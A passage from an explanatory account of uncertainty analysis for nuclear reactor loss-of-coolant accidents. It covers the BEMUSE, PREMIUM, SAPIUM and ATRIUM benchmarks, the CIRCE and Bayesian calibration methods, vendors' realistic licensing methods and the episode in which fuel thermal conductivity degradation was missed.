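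The French safety institute IRSN, successor to IPSN, also scored the teams, much as Cooke's method scores experts. *Information Synthesis in Uncertainty Studies* (Baccou, Chojnacki and Destercke, 2013) used two formulas that rewarded narrow bands and measurements that fell where a team had expected them. IRSN itself came second on one formula and first on the other. UPC and PSI came last on both, probably because they had underestimated the uncertainty of their inputs. Pisa had the least precise bands but did well on accuracy. Some other teams' ranks changed a lot with the formula. GRS came first on one and sixth on the other, while a Czech team using the same code, ATHLET, came eighth and second. The scores rested on four measurements from one test, which are too few to rank ten teams.

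### Fourteen calculations of one plant

In the second half, which Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues described in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant*, the teams calculated a large break in Zion, a full-size American plant that shut down in 1998. Because the LOFT ranges had differed so much, the organisers tried to make the teams' starting points more alike. They supplied plant data and ready-made input files for two of the codes. Three teams listed 20 uncertain inputs, with a range and a distribution for each. For example, the reactor's initial power could vary by 2%, its power after shutdown by 8%, and the fuel's thermal conductivity by 10%, or by 20% at temperatures above 2000 K.

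The teams still disagreed. Their central calculations of the highest cladding temperature ranged from 1185 K (a Japanese team) to 1326 K (the Russian design bureau Gidropress). Only temperatures from 1221 to 1238 K fell within every team's uncertainty band. For the first peak alone, the central calculations spanned 250 K and the bands had no temperature in common. Baccou and colleagues called the results "highly conflicting" for every quantity they examined.

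Three teams varied only the inputs on the common list and left out the uncertainty of the code's own formulas, which made their bands too narrow. Results also differed between codes. For the first peak, TRACE users tended to get central temperatures about 40 K below those of CATHARE users and 70 K below those of ATHLET users. Even two French teams using the same version of CATHARE differed, putting the start of accumulator injection at 12.9 and 14.9 seconds, a gap wider than an uncertainty band of about 1.2 seconds.

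The type of method does not explain the pattern. On LOFT, Pisa's bands were the least precise overall. On Zion, one of Pisa's two entries, which used CATHARE, had the narrowest band for the first peak, at 96 K. The widest, at 294 K, came from a Czech team that sampled its inputs.

### Which inputs mattered

A team that samples its inputs can use the same uncertainty runs to rank the inputs by how much they affected the result. Glaeser and colleagues presented this as an advantage over a PIRT, which takes many hours of expensive experts' time.

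For Zion's cladding temperature, the inputs that ranked high across the teams were:

- **The fuel's thermal conductivity**, which governs the stored heat.
- **Power after shutdown**, meaning decay heat.
- **Critical heat flux and film-boiling heat transfer**, which determine when the rods dry out and how well they cool afterwards.
- **Containment pressure.** Once the flow through the break has slowed, this pressure affects the pressure in the circuit and hence the temperature at which water boils.

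The prominence of fuel properties matches the CSAU experts' choice of stored energy, and the Ankara seminar had noted a German study with the same result. The experts left containment pressure off their list of six dominant phenomena and included emergency-water bypass, which was not among the leading inputs for Zion.

This comparison does not show which ranking is better, because an input's rank depends on the range it was given. The teams varied containment pressure by 15% either way.

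### How wide should the bands have been?

The Zion results allow a rough estimate of the variation between competent teams, which the bands mostly left out. With 14 independent results that follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are typically about 3.4 standard deviations apart. A gap of 250 K implies a standard deviation between teams of about 73 K (130 °F) for the first peak, and a gap of 141 K implies about 41 K (75 °F) for the highest temperature. These figures include differences between codes, so the effect of the user alone should be smaller.

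A band 96 K wide corresponds to a standard deviation of about 29 K if its ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles. Adding an independent standard deviation of 73 K for the difference between teams raises that to 79 K, so the band would need to be about 2.7 times as wide. The widest band, at 294 K, would need to be about 1.3 times as wide. These factors are probably too high, because teams that varied the code's formulas may already have included some of this difference in their bands. The factors still suggest that the teams with the narrowest bands were the most overconfident.

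Glaeser and colleagues were less critical, acknowledging that the differences raise concerns about validity but considering the methods mature enough for licensing. They thought it acceptable for people with different experience to get different bands. Nobody should expect 14 identical answers, but a regulator normally receives only one and cannot tell from its band whether the team behind it resembles the best or the worst of the 14.

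Their recommendations were mostly about the work that comes before the statistics. Teams should get the central calculation right first, because the quality of the band depends on it. They should justify input ranges with experience from checking the code against experiments; some teams had relied on expert judgement and made important ranges too narrow. Glaeser and colleagues also recommended 150 to 200 runs instead of 59, simple random sampling, and extra runs to replace any that crash. More runs would reduce the random variation in each team's bound, but would not bring teams with different central calculations closer together. The organisers wanted the next international project, which became PREMIUM, to study how to measure the uncertainty of the codes' formulas.

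### Pessimistic inputs as a third method

Glaeser compared the GRS method with the combined option, a realistic code with pessimistic inputs, for a large break in a German 1300 MW plant. The pessimistic calculation used unfavourable values for reactor power, decay heat, fuel gap, fuel conductivity and accumulator water temperature. Its peak temperature was above the GRS method's 95/95 limit, which is the comparison that matters most for licensing. But its temperature was below that limit during part of the accident, so the pessimistic inputs did not cover the code's uncertainty throughout.

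A similar check with CIAU on the Bulgarian plant Kozloduy 3 was less favourable to the pessimistic approach. Petruzzi and D'Auria described two pessimistic calculations, one with assumptions the regulator had already accepted and one with milder assumptions chosen to keep the result under the limit. The peak from the milder calculation fell inside CIAU's uncertainty band, so they judged it not pessimistic enough.

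### What agreement can show

Brazil's regulator used the Pisa method, CIAU, as an independent check when it licensed the Angra-2 plant. The applicant's limits and CIAU's differed by less than 20 K, and the regulator approved the applicant's figures. Such a check can expose a faulty input deck, a misjudged range or an arithmetical error. It is most persuasive when the two methods have different weaknesses. At Angra-2 the weaknesses overlapped, because Siemens, like Pisa, had estimated its code's errors from differences between calculations and experiments.

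Agreement between methods cannot show that their shared answer is correct. The codes took many of their formulas from the same small tests, and the Zion teams shared plant data and a list of input ranges. An error in any of these could move every result in the same direction and make the bands overlap more. On LOFT, a measurement could expose such an error, but the teams knew the measurement beforehand, and under the GRS method analysts are supposed to revise their inputs if the band does not contain the data. Zion had no measurement, so Baccou and colleagues could only carry over the scores from LOFT. The four teams that scored best on LOFT agreed better than the full group on Zion's temperatures but not on its times, and they were generally less consistent with one another on Zion than they had been on LOFT.

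Disagreement is more informative, because if two bands do not overlap, at least one of them is wrong. Whether disagreement matters for safety depends on the margin. The highest upper limit that any team gave for Zion's first peak was 1393 K, 84 K below the legal limit of 1477 K, so all 14 teams would have passed the plant on that peak. If the owner had raised the power until one team's upper limit reached 1470 K, that team would still have passed the plant, but several others would probably have failed it.

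## How uncertain are the formulas inside the codes, and how is that measured?

Most BEMUSE teams had to decide how wrong a formula for heat transfer or friction might be before they could vary it. Lewis had doubted that anyone had good grounds for such judgments. The OECD's next project, PREMIUM, tried to replace these judgments with estimates from experiments.

### Working backwards from a thermometer

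The error in a few closure relations is easy to find. For example, an experimenter can blow steam through a tube with a known heat input, measure the wall and steam temperatures, and calculate the heat-transfer coefficient from these values. The error is the difference between this coefficient and the one the formula gives.

During reflood, no instrument can measure the drag on a droplet or the heat passing from steam to water inside a bundle of rods. Experimenters instead measure cladding temperatures, along with pressure differences that show roughly how much water is in the bundle. Each cladding temperature depends on the heat flowing from the wall to the steam, from the wall to the droplets and from the steam to the droplets, and on the friction that carries the droplets upward. Analysts therefore have to infer the errors in the formulas from the errors in the code's results, a process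 called inverse uncertainty quantification.

A test rarely determines a unique set of corrections to a code's formulas. Suppose the cooling at some height is proportional to f × h, where f multiplies the code's friction formula and h its heat-transfer formula, and a test shows 0.90 times the cooling that the code calculates. The pairs (1.2, 0.75), (0.9, 1.0) and (0.75, 1.2) all fit perfectly. In the first and third, one formula gives too much and the other too little, so the errors partly cancel. If friction matters less at another pressure, so that cooling is proportional to √f × h, the three pairs predict 0.82, 0.95 and 1.04 times the code's value, a difference of up to about a quarter.

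### A wrong coefficient or a wrong formula

A closure relation can have a wrong coefficient or leave out a physical effect. The coefficient of 0.023 in the Dittus–Boelter formula, for example, might be slightly too low for a rod bundle, and an analyst can correct it with a multiplier. Leaving out an effect is called model-form error. The formula omits the effect of the grids that hold fuel rods apart, which stir the steam and improve cooling for a short distance above them. If the improvement is 30% just above a grid and zero further up, the right coefficient is 0.030 in one place and 0.023 in the other, so any single value is wrong somewhere.

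A code can represent uncertainty about which formula is right by choosing at random among rival formulas. *An Integrated Approach for Characterization of Uncertainty*, by Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh, describes how GRS did this with three formulas for critical heat flux (the heat flow at which a rod dries out), weighting each by its credibility. This covers the disagreement between the formulas but not an error that all three share. Pourgol-Mohamad and his co-authors expected any numerical treatment of model error to rely mainly on expert judgement, because so much of the evidence comes from scaled-down facilities.

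### Fitting a range: the CIRCE method

An expert who sets a range draws on published comparisons and experience with the code. This is quick, but safety authorities often question the result. The French atomic energy commission (CEA) developed a statistical alternative, CIRCE, for its code CATHARE. The analyst attaches a multiplier λ to each doubtful formula and assumes that its value varies from test to test, following a normal or log-normal distribution. For one multiplier and test number i,

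measured value − calculated value = sᵢ × (λᵢ − 1) + eᵢ

where sᵢ is how much the calculated result changes per unit change in the multiplier, and eᵢ is the measurement error. The analyst finds sᵢ by running the code with slightly different multipliers. CIRCE then estimates the mean and spread of λ that would make the observed differences most probable.

Suppose s is −400 °C in each of three tests and the differences are −60, +20 and +100 °C. Ignoring measurement error, the multipliers λ are 1.15, 0.95 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.16. The analyst can then sample λ from a distribution with that mean and standard deviation in a plant calculation.

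The method assumes that the code responds linearly to the multipliers (or to their logarithms), and it ignores correlations between them. With a small set of tests it can handle one to three multipliers. Fitting several at once also brings back the ambiguity of the friction example. If two formulas affect the temperature equally in every test, the data determine only their combined spread, and the fit can assign nearly all of it to one formula.

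### Bayesian calibration and the discrepancy term

CIRCE has no separate term for model-form error, which ends up in the spread of the multipliers. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan gave it its own term in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In simplified form, their equation is

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here y is the measurement under conditions x, η is the code's result with coefficient θ, δ is the discrepancy that would remain even with the best θ, and ε is measurement error. The analyst gives θ and δ probability distributions and updates both with the data using Bayes' theorem. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated δ as a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values are similar under similar conditions.

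Take one multiplier θ on a heat-transfer formula. With θ = 1 the code calculates that the cladding heats up by 500 °C, and each increase of 0.1 in θ lowers this by 40 °C. A test measures 440 °C. Before the test, the analyst considers three possible sources for the difference of −60 °C:

| Source | Standard deviation | Effect on temperature | Variance (°C²) | Share of the −60 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
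| Coefficient θ | 0.2 | 80 °C | 6400 | −38 °C |
| Discrepancy δ | 60 °C | 60 °C | 3600 | −21 °C |
| Measurement ε | 10 °C | 10 °C | 100 | −1 °C |

If all three distributions are normal and centred on θ = 1, δ = 0 and ε = 0, Bayes' theorem divides the difference among them in proportion to their variances. The best estimate of θ rises from 1 to about 1.10, and its standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

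If the analyst leaves δ out, θ moves to 1.15 and its standard deviation falls to 0.025. The coefficient looks accurately known because it has been adjusted to make up for any other errors. Running the test ten times with the same average result would cut the standard deviation to 0.008 without δ but leave it at 0.12 with δ, because repetition averages out measurement error but not an error that is the same every time.

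Including δ gives a more realistic answer, but the split between 38 and 21 °C came from the analyst's own starting figures of 80 and 60 °C, which the test could not check. The split matters when the analyst applies the code to a plant. Suppose the plant's rods stay dry for longer, so that a change in θ has twice the effect. The code overstates the plant's temperature by 120 °C if the whole error was in the coefficient, but it may not overstate it at all if the coefficient was right and the discrepancy came from something peculiar to the test. A Gaussian process helps little here, because far from the test conditions its predictions return to its starting assumptions.

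Tests under varied conditions can separate θ from δ when the two depend differently on those conditions. Direct measurements of the formula in a separate-effects test are better, where they exist.

### PREMIUM: same tests, very different ranges

PREMIUM ran from 2012 to 2015. According to OECD-NEA's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark* (2017), sixteen organisations took part. They first estimated uncertainty ranges for their reflood formulas from tests at FEBA, a German bundle of 25 full-length, electrically heated rods. Six tests were available, at two water speeds (3.8 and 5.8 cm/s) and three pressures (2.2, 4.1 and 6.2 bar). They then used the ranges, unchanged, to predict tests at PERICLES, a French facility, without seeing the results.

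Each team chose two to six formulas, and users of the same code often chose different ones. The table gives some of their multiplier ranges, where 1 leaves the code's formula unchanged. The multipliers do not always apply to exactly the same formula, but CEA's and IRSN's do.

| Team | Code | Method | Heat transfer from dry rods | Friction between steam and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | CATHARE | CIRCE | 0.73–1.44 | 0.73–0.77 |
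| IRSN | CATHARE | DIPE | 0.58–1.56 | 0.1–7.3 |
| KAERI (Korea) | COBRA | CIRCE | 0.90–1.18 | 0.82–0.85 |
| KAERI | COBRA | Bayesian updating | 0.80–1.26 | 0.49–1.49 |
| Tractebel (Belgium) | RELAP5 | repeated sampling | 0.7–1.3 | 0.7–3.4 |

The two French teams roughly agree on heat transfer. For friction, CEA's upper limit is 5% above its lower limit, while IRSN's is 73 times its lower limit, although both teams used the same six tests and the same version of the code. OECD-NEA attributed the gap mainly to the methods' different assumptions about how the multipliers depend on one another. IRSN's method, DIPE, changes a multiplier and counts how many measured points the calculations cover. If temperature depends only weakly on friction, the friction multiplier needs a very wide range to cover those points. CEA's method, CIRCE, fits the multipliers together, so heat transfer can account for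 most of the scatter and leave almost none for friction.

Neither result is a believable estimate of the uncertainty in friction alone. No experiment measures friction between steam and droplets to within a few per cent, and the project's report called the narrowest ranges physically unrealistic. It concluded that a range is valid only with the other multipliers that the team fitted, so another analyst cannot use it alone. For example, KAERI's two entries had very different friction ranges but produced very similar uncertainty bands for the temperatures.

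Fitting can also shift the centre of a range. The Belgian organisation Bel V arrived at a friction multiplier of 0.077, which divides the formula's friction by 13 based on data from one small bundle. Some teams tried predictions with and without such shifts and found that the ranges carried over better to PERICLES without them. This makes sense, because the developers had based the original formulas on many more experiments than FEBA.

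### What happened at the second facility

PERICLES has 357 heated rods in three side-by-side assemblies. In most of the six tests, the middle assembly had about 44% more power than its neighbours, so steam and water could also move sideways. The pressures (3 and 4 bar) were within FEBA's range, and the water speeds were similar. Going from one rod bundle to another is a much smaller step than going from a rod bundle to a reactor.

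IRSN counted how often the teams' bands contained the measured value. The bands should have covered about 95% of the measurements.

| Measurement | FEBA (same tests used for fitting) | PERICLES (blind) |
|---|---|---|
| Cladding temperature | 88% | 60% |
| Time when the rod quenched | 77% | 70% |
| All | 83% | 65% |

The 70% is somewhat generous. Some quench-time bands had no upper limit because the calculation stopped before the rods quenched, and for those bands IRSN counted any measurement above the lower limit as covered.

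The first column is a weak test because a range fitted to six experiments should reproduce them, yet the teams still fell short. Several had fitted their ranges only to cladding temperatures and then missed the quench times. The blind column is much better evidence of how the ranges would perform in a new situation.

Six of the sixteen PERICLES entries had uncertainty bands that covered the measured temperatures almost everywhere, and all six bands were wide or very wide. One came from the Paul Scherrer Institute, which had set its ranges by expert judgement, literature and a visual comparison with FEBA, so the formal methods had no clear advantage in coverage. GRS had a very wide band but still missed many measurements, because its central calculation predicted temperatures that were far too high. PREMIUM's participants blamed the misses partly on gaps in the description of the facility,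 such as heat losses through its housing, and not only on the formulas.

The Catalan team, UPC, later repeated its CIRCE analysis with the University of Pisa's method to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team. It kept the code and the choice of formulas the same. Pisa's method allows each multiplier to vary as long as the overall match to the data does not get much worse. For heat transfer between the wall and water, CIRCE gave a multiplier range of 0.75–1.37 and Pisa's method gave 0.59–1.26. These ranges agree far more closely than the different teams' results did, which suggests that much of the spread in PREMIUM came from earlier choices about which formulas to vary and which measurements to fit. The comparison is a little uneven because UPC used all six tests with CIRCE and only one with Pisa's method.

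### SAPIUM: agreeing on the steps

*Development of good practice guidance for quantification of thermal-hydraulic code model input* blamed the differences in PREMIUM largely on a lack of clear guidance. The SAPIUM project worked on such guidance from January 2017 to September 2019, and the result appeared as OECD-NEA's *SAPIUM* (2023). It divides the work into five parts:

1. Specify the accident, the quantities of interest and the requirements.
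2. Collect experiments and assess whether they suit the problem.
3. Choose the code and check how well it simulates those experiments.
4. Estimate the ranges of the doubtful formulas.
5. Check the ranges against experiments.

The analyst then judges whether the ranges are good enough for a plant. Most of the guidance covers decisions that PREMIUM had left to each team, and only the fourth part is statistics. It contained no application, so it could not show whether teams that followed it would agree.

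### ATRIUM: trying the steps out

The ATRIUM project began in 2022, with 21 institutions from 11 countries, to find out how uncertain these formulas are. It studies an accident with an intermediate break, smaller than the large break in the CSAU demonstration. According to *OECD-NEA ATRIUM Activity* (Choi, Heo and Lee, 2024), the teams first study two phenomena in simpler tests: critical flow, and heat transfer after the fuel rods have dried out. Critical flow is the maximum rate at which fluid can escape through a break, however low the pressure outside.

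Ghione, Sargentini and Damblin (2025) presented the results up to November 2025 in *How to quantify uncertainties in thermal-hydraulic simulations for nuclear safety*. For critical flow, they considered a team's ranges confirmed if the resulting bands covered at least 95% of the measurements, and only teams that used a hierarchical (two-level) approach met this standard.

In a one-level approach, the analyst assumes the multiplier has the same unknown value in every test. In a hierarchical approach such as CIRCE, the value can differ between tests, and the analyst estimates how much it varies. Suppose the best multiplier varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 0.25, and there are 100 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then about ±0.05. In a one-level approach, the analyst uses this interval as the range of the multiplier, but only about 16% of the individual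 tests fall inside it. Adding more tests narrows the range, so it covers even fewer of them. The hierarchical range is the relevant one because the next accident is more like another test than like the average of past tests. This range also includes some model-form error, since a formula that leaves something out will need different multipliers under different conditions.

Ghione and colleagues work at CEA, which developed CIRCE, the method this result favours, though their affiliation does not affect the arithmetic. In November 2025 they were still writing the article that would explain the result.

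CEA's own analysis is an example of a successful fit. Its engineers kept 323 measurements of flow through nozzles, on which CATHARE's average error was 1.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.5%. They fitted one multiplier for flashing, the sudden boiling of water as its pressure falls, and another for friction at the wall. The flashing multiplier had a median of 1.41 and a 95% range of 0.53 to 3.72. The top of that range is seven times the bottom, but the calculated flow is off by only a few per cent because it depends weakly on flashing. In a problem where flashing mattered more, the same range would produce a very wide band of results.

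For 48 of the measurements, the code did not respond in the way that CIRCE requires. CEA took them out of the fit and used them as a check. The bands covered all 48, and all but 3 of the 275 measurements in the fit. Because the 48 came from the same series of nozzle tests as the fitted data, this was an easier test than PERICLES.

CEA had also discarded the tests on the shortest nozzles, in which the flow is very sensitive to the exact shape of the opening. Only two or three of the ten groups fitted any tests on nozzles no longer than they were wide, while eight fitted some on longer nozzles. The most common reasons for leaving out the short-nozzle tests were that the code did not simulate them well enough and that it saved computing time. Leaving out tests the code predicts badly is reasonable if the analyst never applies the ranges to similar conditions. Otherwise it removes the strongest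 evidence of the formula's error.

The second exercise, on dried-out rods, produced less agreement. Four teams considered the rod-bundle tests from THTF, an Oak Ridge facility, the least representative of the available data, while three considered them the most representative. Code developers and code users tended to disagree with each other. Again, only a hierarchical approach passed the coverage check. The participants agreed that the guidance does not replace experts, but reduces the role of their judgement and makes them justify their choices.

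In the third and hardest exercise, the teams apply their ranges to an intermediate break at LSTF, the 1:48 integral facility in Japan. OECD-NEA hopes this will check the ranges at a larger scale and perhaps justify using them for a reactor. In November 2025 the work was still under way, with thirteen contributions expected, so ATRIUM had not yet shown that ranges from simple tests hold in a whole circuit.

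GRS (2025) examined reflood tests from FEBA, PERICLES and the American FLECHT series for its code ATHLET. It said the improvements its inverse method still needed included a larger set of experiments and a comparison of different metrics for approximate Bayesian computation. In this technique, the analyst samples many values of a coefficient and keeps those whose calculated results are close enough to the measurements. The metric defines "close enough". A stricter metric gives a narrower range of values, so the choice of metric affects the answer in much the same way as the choice of prior for δ.

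### Formulas learned from data

Engineers can also try to reduce model-form error by replacing the fixed formula with a machine-learned one, such as a neural network that calculates a heat-transfer coefficient from pressure, flow and steam fraction. A network can capture effects that a formula with three constants cannot, such as the extra cooling above a grid. Critical heat flux is well suited to this approach because experimenters have measured it many thousands of times in heated tubes, and a network can be trained directly on those measurements.

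When the quantity a network predicts can't be measured directly, engineers have to train the network inside the system code, on measured temperatures and pressures. Compensating errors then become a problem again, and a worse one. Errors in two multipliers can offset each other in only a few ways, but errors in two networks with hundreds of adjustable weights can offset each other differently at every pressure and flow while still matching the tests.

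The usual evidence for a learned formula is its accuracy on data withheld from training, but what that accuracy shows depends on how the engineer chooses the withheld data. Suppose there are 1000 measurements from 20 test series of 50 each. If the engineer withholds 10% at random, the network still trains on about 45 measurements from each series, made with the same tube, instruments and operators as the withheld ones. A good score then shows that it can fill gaps between known points. Withholding whole series, or a whole facility, tests whether the network also works on experiments it has not seen, as PREMIUM did for much simpler corrections at PERICLES.

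## What did reactor vendors gain from realistic methods, and what did the methods miss?

Reactor vendors were selling realistic methods long before projects such as PREMIUM set out to measure how uncertain the codes' formulas were. A lower calculated temperature leaves more room below the 2200 °F limit, which a plant owner can use to run the reactor harder. In 1988 Boyack and colleagues listed the likely uses, which included higher power, longer periods between refuellings, keeping fuel in the core longer, and looser technical specifications (the operating limits written into a plant's licence).

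### The approved methods

General Electric's 1985 method for boiling-water reactors, SAFER/GESTR, came before the revised rule and still had to satisfy Appendix K. The company made one realistic calculation and another with the features that the appendix required, used the difference to work out an allowance, and added it to the realistic result. The NRC also wanted the resulting licensing temperature to exceed a realistic upper bound, which it capped at 1600 °F. So the realistic calculation mainly served to check that the pessimistic features were pessimistic enough, whereas CSAU drops those features and relies on the uncertainty analysis. By 1988, according to Boyack and colleagues, engineers had used SAFER/GESTR to look for emergency cooling requirements that BWR/4 plants, an older type of boiling-water reactor, could relax.

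Westinghouse's first realistic large-break method, which the NRC approved in 1996, stayed closer to CSAU. It fitted response surfaces to results from WCOBRA/TRAC, Westinghouse's version of a national-laboratory code that models the flow inside the reactor vessel in three dimensions. In 2004 the NRC approved its successor, ASTRUM, which replaces the response surfaces with 124 randomly sampled runs.

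Framatome submitted its method, EMF-2103, in August 2001. The NRC approved it in April 2003 after asking 139 formal questions, by Carlson's count. Framatome's analysts make at least 59 runs. For each run, they draw values for the phenomena that ranked high and for the state of the plant, such as the reactor's power, the time the emergency diesels take to start, and how far the fuel is through its life.

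Framatome also treats break size as a random input, while the CSAU group fixed the accident first. Mendizábal Sanz had counted the search for the worst break size among the margins that make a 95/95 claim sufficient, and sampling the size gives up some of that margin. Suppose one run in ten has a break near the worst size, and all the hottest results come from those runs. The 95th percentile over all runs is then only the median of the runs near the worst size. Sampling the size is defensible if breaks near the worst size are that unlikely, but no one has data on how often large pipes break at each size.

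The NRC's approval restricted the Framatome method to plants whose cores refill from the bottom. If the calculation showed the cladding quenching during blowdown, the plant's owner had to supply further justification.

Small breaks stayed under Appendix K for longer than large ones. *The Development of a Realistic LOCA Evaluation Model* (Frepoli and Ohkawa, 2011), written by two Westinghouse employees, explains why the company wanted to change this. Plant owners were asking for margin to raise power and operate more flexibly, and for some plants the pessimistic small-break calculation put oxidation "artificially" close to its limit. In 2005 Westinghouse began work on FULL SPECTRUM LOCA, a single method for breaks of every size.

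This meant drawing up one ranking table instead of two. The table has 13 highly ranked phenomena, including five of the six at the top of the CSAU list. It does not name the sixth, two-phase pump flow, but it does name the resistance along the path to the break. Most of the additions matter in smaller breaks. The old code had only one momentum balance for the steam and water in the pipes, so Westinghouse replaced that part with one that has a separate balance for each. It then checked the break-flow model against tests with openings from 0.4 to 500 mm across.

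*System Level Phenomena Observed in the Westinghouse Full Spectrum LOCA Methodology* (Shockling, Frepoli and Ohkawa, 2011) describes runs of Westinghouse's new code for a three-loop plant with typical input values. Large breaks gave higher temperatures than small ones, and Shockling and colleagues took this as confirmation that realistic analysis had gained margin for small breaks. Runs with typical values cannot show how much of that margin would remain after the uncertainty analysis.

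When the NRC approved the method, it required analysts to record their seeds and inputs before the runs begin, to discourage them from trying again with new random numbers. If they later change an input to get under a limit, they must report the change and the results that prompted it.

### Where the margin went

Before-and-after figures for a single plant are hard to find, partly because vendors treat much of this work as proprietary. The published results still give an idea of how much room was left in different cases:

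| Calculation | Peak cladding temperature | Room below 2200 °F |
|---|---|---|
| CSAU demonstration, four-loop plant, 1988 | 1572 °F | 628 °F |
| Framatome's sample four-loop plant, 2003 | 1686 °F | 514 °F |
| 11 Westinghouse reactors, 2012 | above 2000 °F | less than 200 °F |

Carlson's sample plant had a peaking factor (the ratio of power at the hottest spot to the average) of 2.62. A higher permitted factor gives the core designer more freedom, for example to put old fuel at the edge of the core to protect the reactor vessel.

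The table covers different plants and codes, so it does not show how much margin any one owner used. Some of the 11 reactors may have had little margin to begin with. But all 11 used Westinghouse's realistic methods, and the large margin in the CSAU demonstration clearly did not predict how much they would have.

Owners gain most directly from using margin, because a plant that can run at higher power sells more electricity. Vendors gain by selling the analysis, and customers may get cheaper electricity. If the calculation is wrong and the accident happens, the owner loses a reactor, but the people living nearby bear the risk of a radioactive release and have little say in how close to the limit the plant runs.

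In *Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty Analysis of LBLOCA*, Blake, Gavrus and colleagues (2010) argued for recovering margin. They worked for two Canadian plant operators and an engineering company, and studied the CANDU reactor, whose power surges briefly when it loses coolant. Traditional analysis sets every important parameter to its worst permitted value at once. They argued that this makes margins look small and leads to power reductions, operating restrictions and design changes that complicate running the plant. These measures against an extremely rare accident may do little for overall safety.

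That argument is strongest where a restriction creates another risk, as when a limit on power in the hottest fuel makes it harder to protect the vessel. It is weaker when the owner uses the margin simply to produce more electricity. Regulators also rely on unused margin when research reveals a new problem. After experiments showed that cladding could become brittle sooner than the rules assumed, NRC staff decided that operating reactors needed no immediate action, partly because the analyses were still conservative. An owner who has already used up that margin has less protection if research reveals another problem.

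### Fuel that conducts heat less well as it ages

Fission damages a fuel pellet's crystal structure, cracks the pellet and leaves new elements in it, which makes it harder for heat to escape. Engineers call this thermal conductivity degradation. At the same power, an old pellet is hotter inside than a new one, so it releases more stored heat into the cladding when a pipe breaks. Engineers measure the ageing by burn-up, the energy produced per tonne of uranium, in gigawatt-days per tonne (GWd/t).

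The main account of what went wrong is the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), the transcript of a meeting where NRC staff explained the problem to the committee. Vendors use a separate fuel code to calculate the state of the rods before the accident, then pass the result to the system code. Developers of the older fuel codes left the degradation out because the early measurements were inconclusive. The best evidence came from Halden, a research reactor in Norway, where experimenters drilled into pellets and inserted thermocouples. Before 1990, the public Halden data on fuel temperature went up to only about 40 GWd/t, whereas the NRC now licenses fuel up to 62 GWd/t.

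A second measurement helped conceal the error. Some of the gas that fission produces escapes from the fuel pellets, and engineers can measure how much by puncturing a used rod. Hotter fuel releases more gas, so the old codes, which calculated temperatures that were too low, should have predicted too little. But the rate at which gas diffuses through a pellet in a reactor is hard to measure, and developers adjusted that value until the calculated gas release matched the measurements. The codes could then be right about the gas and wrong about the temperature. PREMIUM had the same problem of compensating errors, but here the rods were real and the match looked like good validation. When the NRC's contractor corrected the agency's own fuel code, FRAPCON, it also had to change four or five of the parameters in the gas model.

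NRC staff gave a rule of thumb that fuel is about 58 °F (32 °C) hotter for every 10 GWd/t of burnup, which would be about 230 °F at 40 GWd/t. The effect on the cladding during an accident varies more, because old fuel usually runs at lower power.

The formula for pellet temperature from the 1989 demonstration shows how the two effects compete. A fresh rod that produces 30 kW per metre and has a conductivity of 3 W/(m·K) is on average about 400 °C hotter than its surface. Suppose an older rod produces 27 kW per metre and its conductivity has fallen to 2.4. The old formula, which still uses 3, gives 360 °C, so the analyst concludes that the fresh rod is hotter. The correct figure is about 450 °C. An analyst who corrected only the previously limiting rod would miss that the older rod is now the hottest.

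### Was the ranking or the formula at fault?

The 1989 experts were right to put stored energy on their short list, and the group varied fuel conductivity over a range meant to allow for the fuel's age.

The error was in the formula in the vendors' fuel codes, which centred the range on the wrong value. In the example above, a range of 10% either side of 3 W/(m·K), like the one on the BEMUSE teams' common list, stops at 2.7, so it excludes the true value of 2.4 however many runs the analyst makes.

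A better ranking table might still have given a warning. If the 1989 panel had rated knowledge as well as importance, separately for fresh and old fuel, it could hardly have rated knowledge of conductivity at high burn-up as good, because the public measurements stopped at 40 GWd/t. The experts would also have had to revisit the table as owners began to keep fuel in the core for longer, which none of CSAU's 14 steps requires.

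Paul Clifford of the NRC staff told the committee that the root cause was the use of old codes well beyond the range they were built for, while plants used their fuel more aggressively. He said one could argue that the NRC should not have allowed a burn-up of 62 GWd/t if it had data only up to 40. Boyack and colleagues had listed higher burn-up among the benefits of recovered margin. Owners also had other reasons to want it, but those who used recovered margin this way moved their fuel into the region where the formula was least accurate.

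### From notice to correction

The NRC issued its first information notice on the degradation on 8 October 2009. Such notices tell plant owners about a problem but do not require them to act. In December 2011 Westinghouse reported that, in its analysis of one plant, the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature by more than 100 °F. On 13 December the NRC issued a second notice, specifically about realistic accident models (NRC, *Information Notices*).

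On 16 February 2012 the NRC sent formal letters to the owners of the 11 reactors in the table. Lyon (2012), in *10 CFR 50.54(f) Letter Courtesy Copies RE Thermal Conductivity Degradation*, wrote that the NRC would use the answers to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the reactors' licences. The NRC gave owners until 19 March to reply and said staff would recommend operating restrictions for any plant whose owner could not show that it met the limit. Another 23 plants with Westinghouse models received copies.

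Other vendors had the same problem. In *ECCS Computer Codes wrong for Davis Besse and TMI and Oconee*, the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert reposted a notice summarising a report from AREVA, Framatome's successor. Correcting AREVA's fuel codes for Babcock & Wilcox reactors put the calculated peak above 2200 °F. The affected plants included the three Oconee reactors and Three Mile Island 1.

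By February 2013 the NRC had received 50 to 60 reports. Some owners found little or no effect, while others found an effect of 200 or 300 °F. An increase of 300 °F would have left the plant in the CSAU demonstration under the limit but put a plant already above 2000 °F over it.

Critics thought the agency had been slow. In *Nuclear fuel at 11 Westinghouse PWRs at risk*, Beyond Nuclear objected that the industry had already had three years and was getting another month. The group also disputed the 2200 °F limit itself. NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95* examined a 2009 petition by Mark Leyse, who likewise claimed that the limit is not conservative. If that were right, even a correctly calculated margin would be too small.

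The delay is hard to defend, since Halden had provided convincing evidence in the 1990s. But the error concerned calculations of an accident that has never happened. The limit applies to calculated results, so exceeding it meant that an owner could no longer show that the plant was safe enough, not that fuel was failing in an operating reactor.

### The duty to report errors

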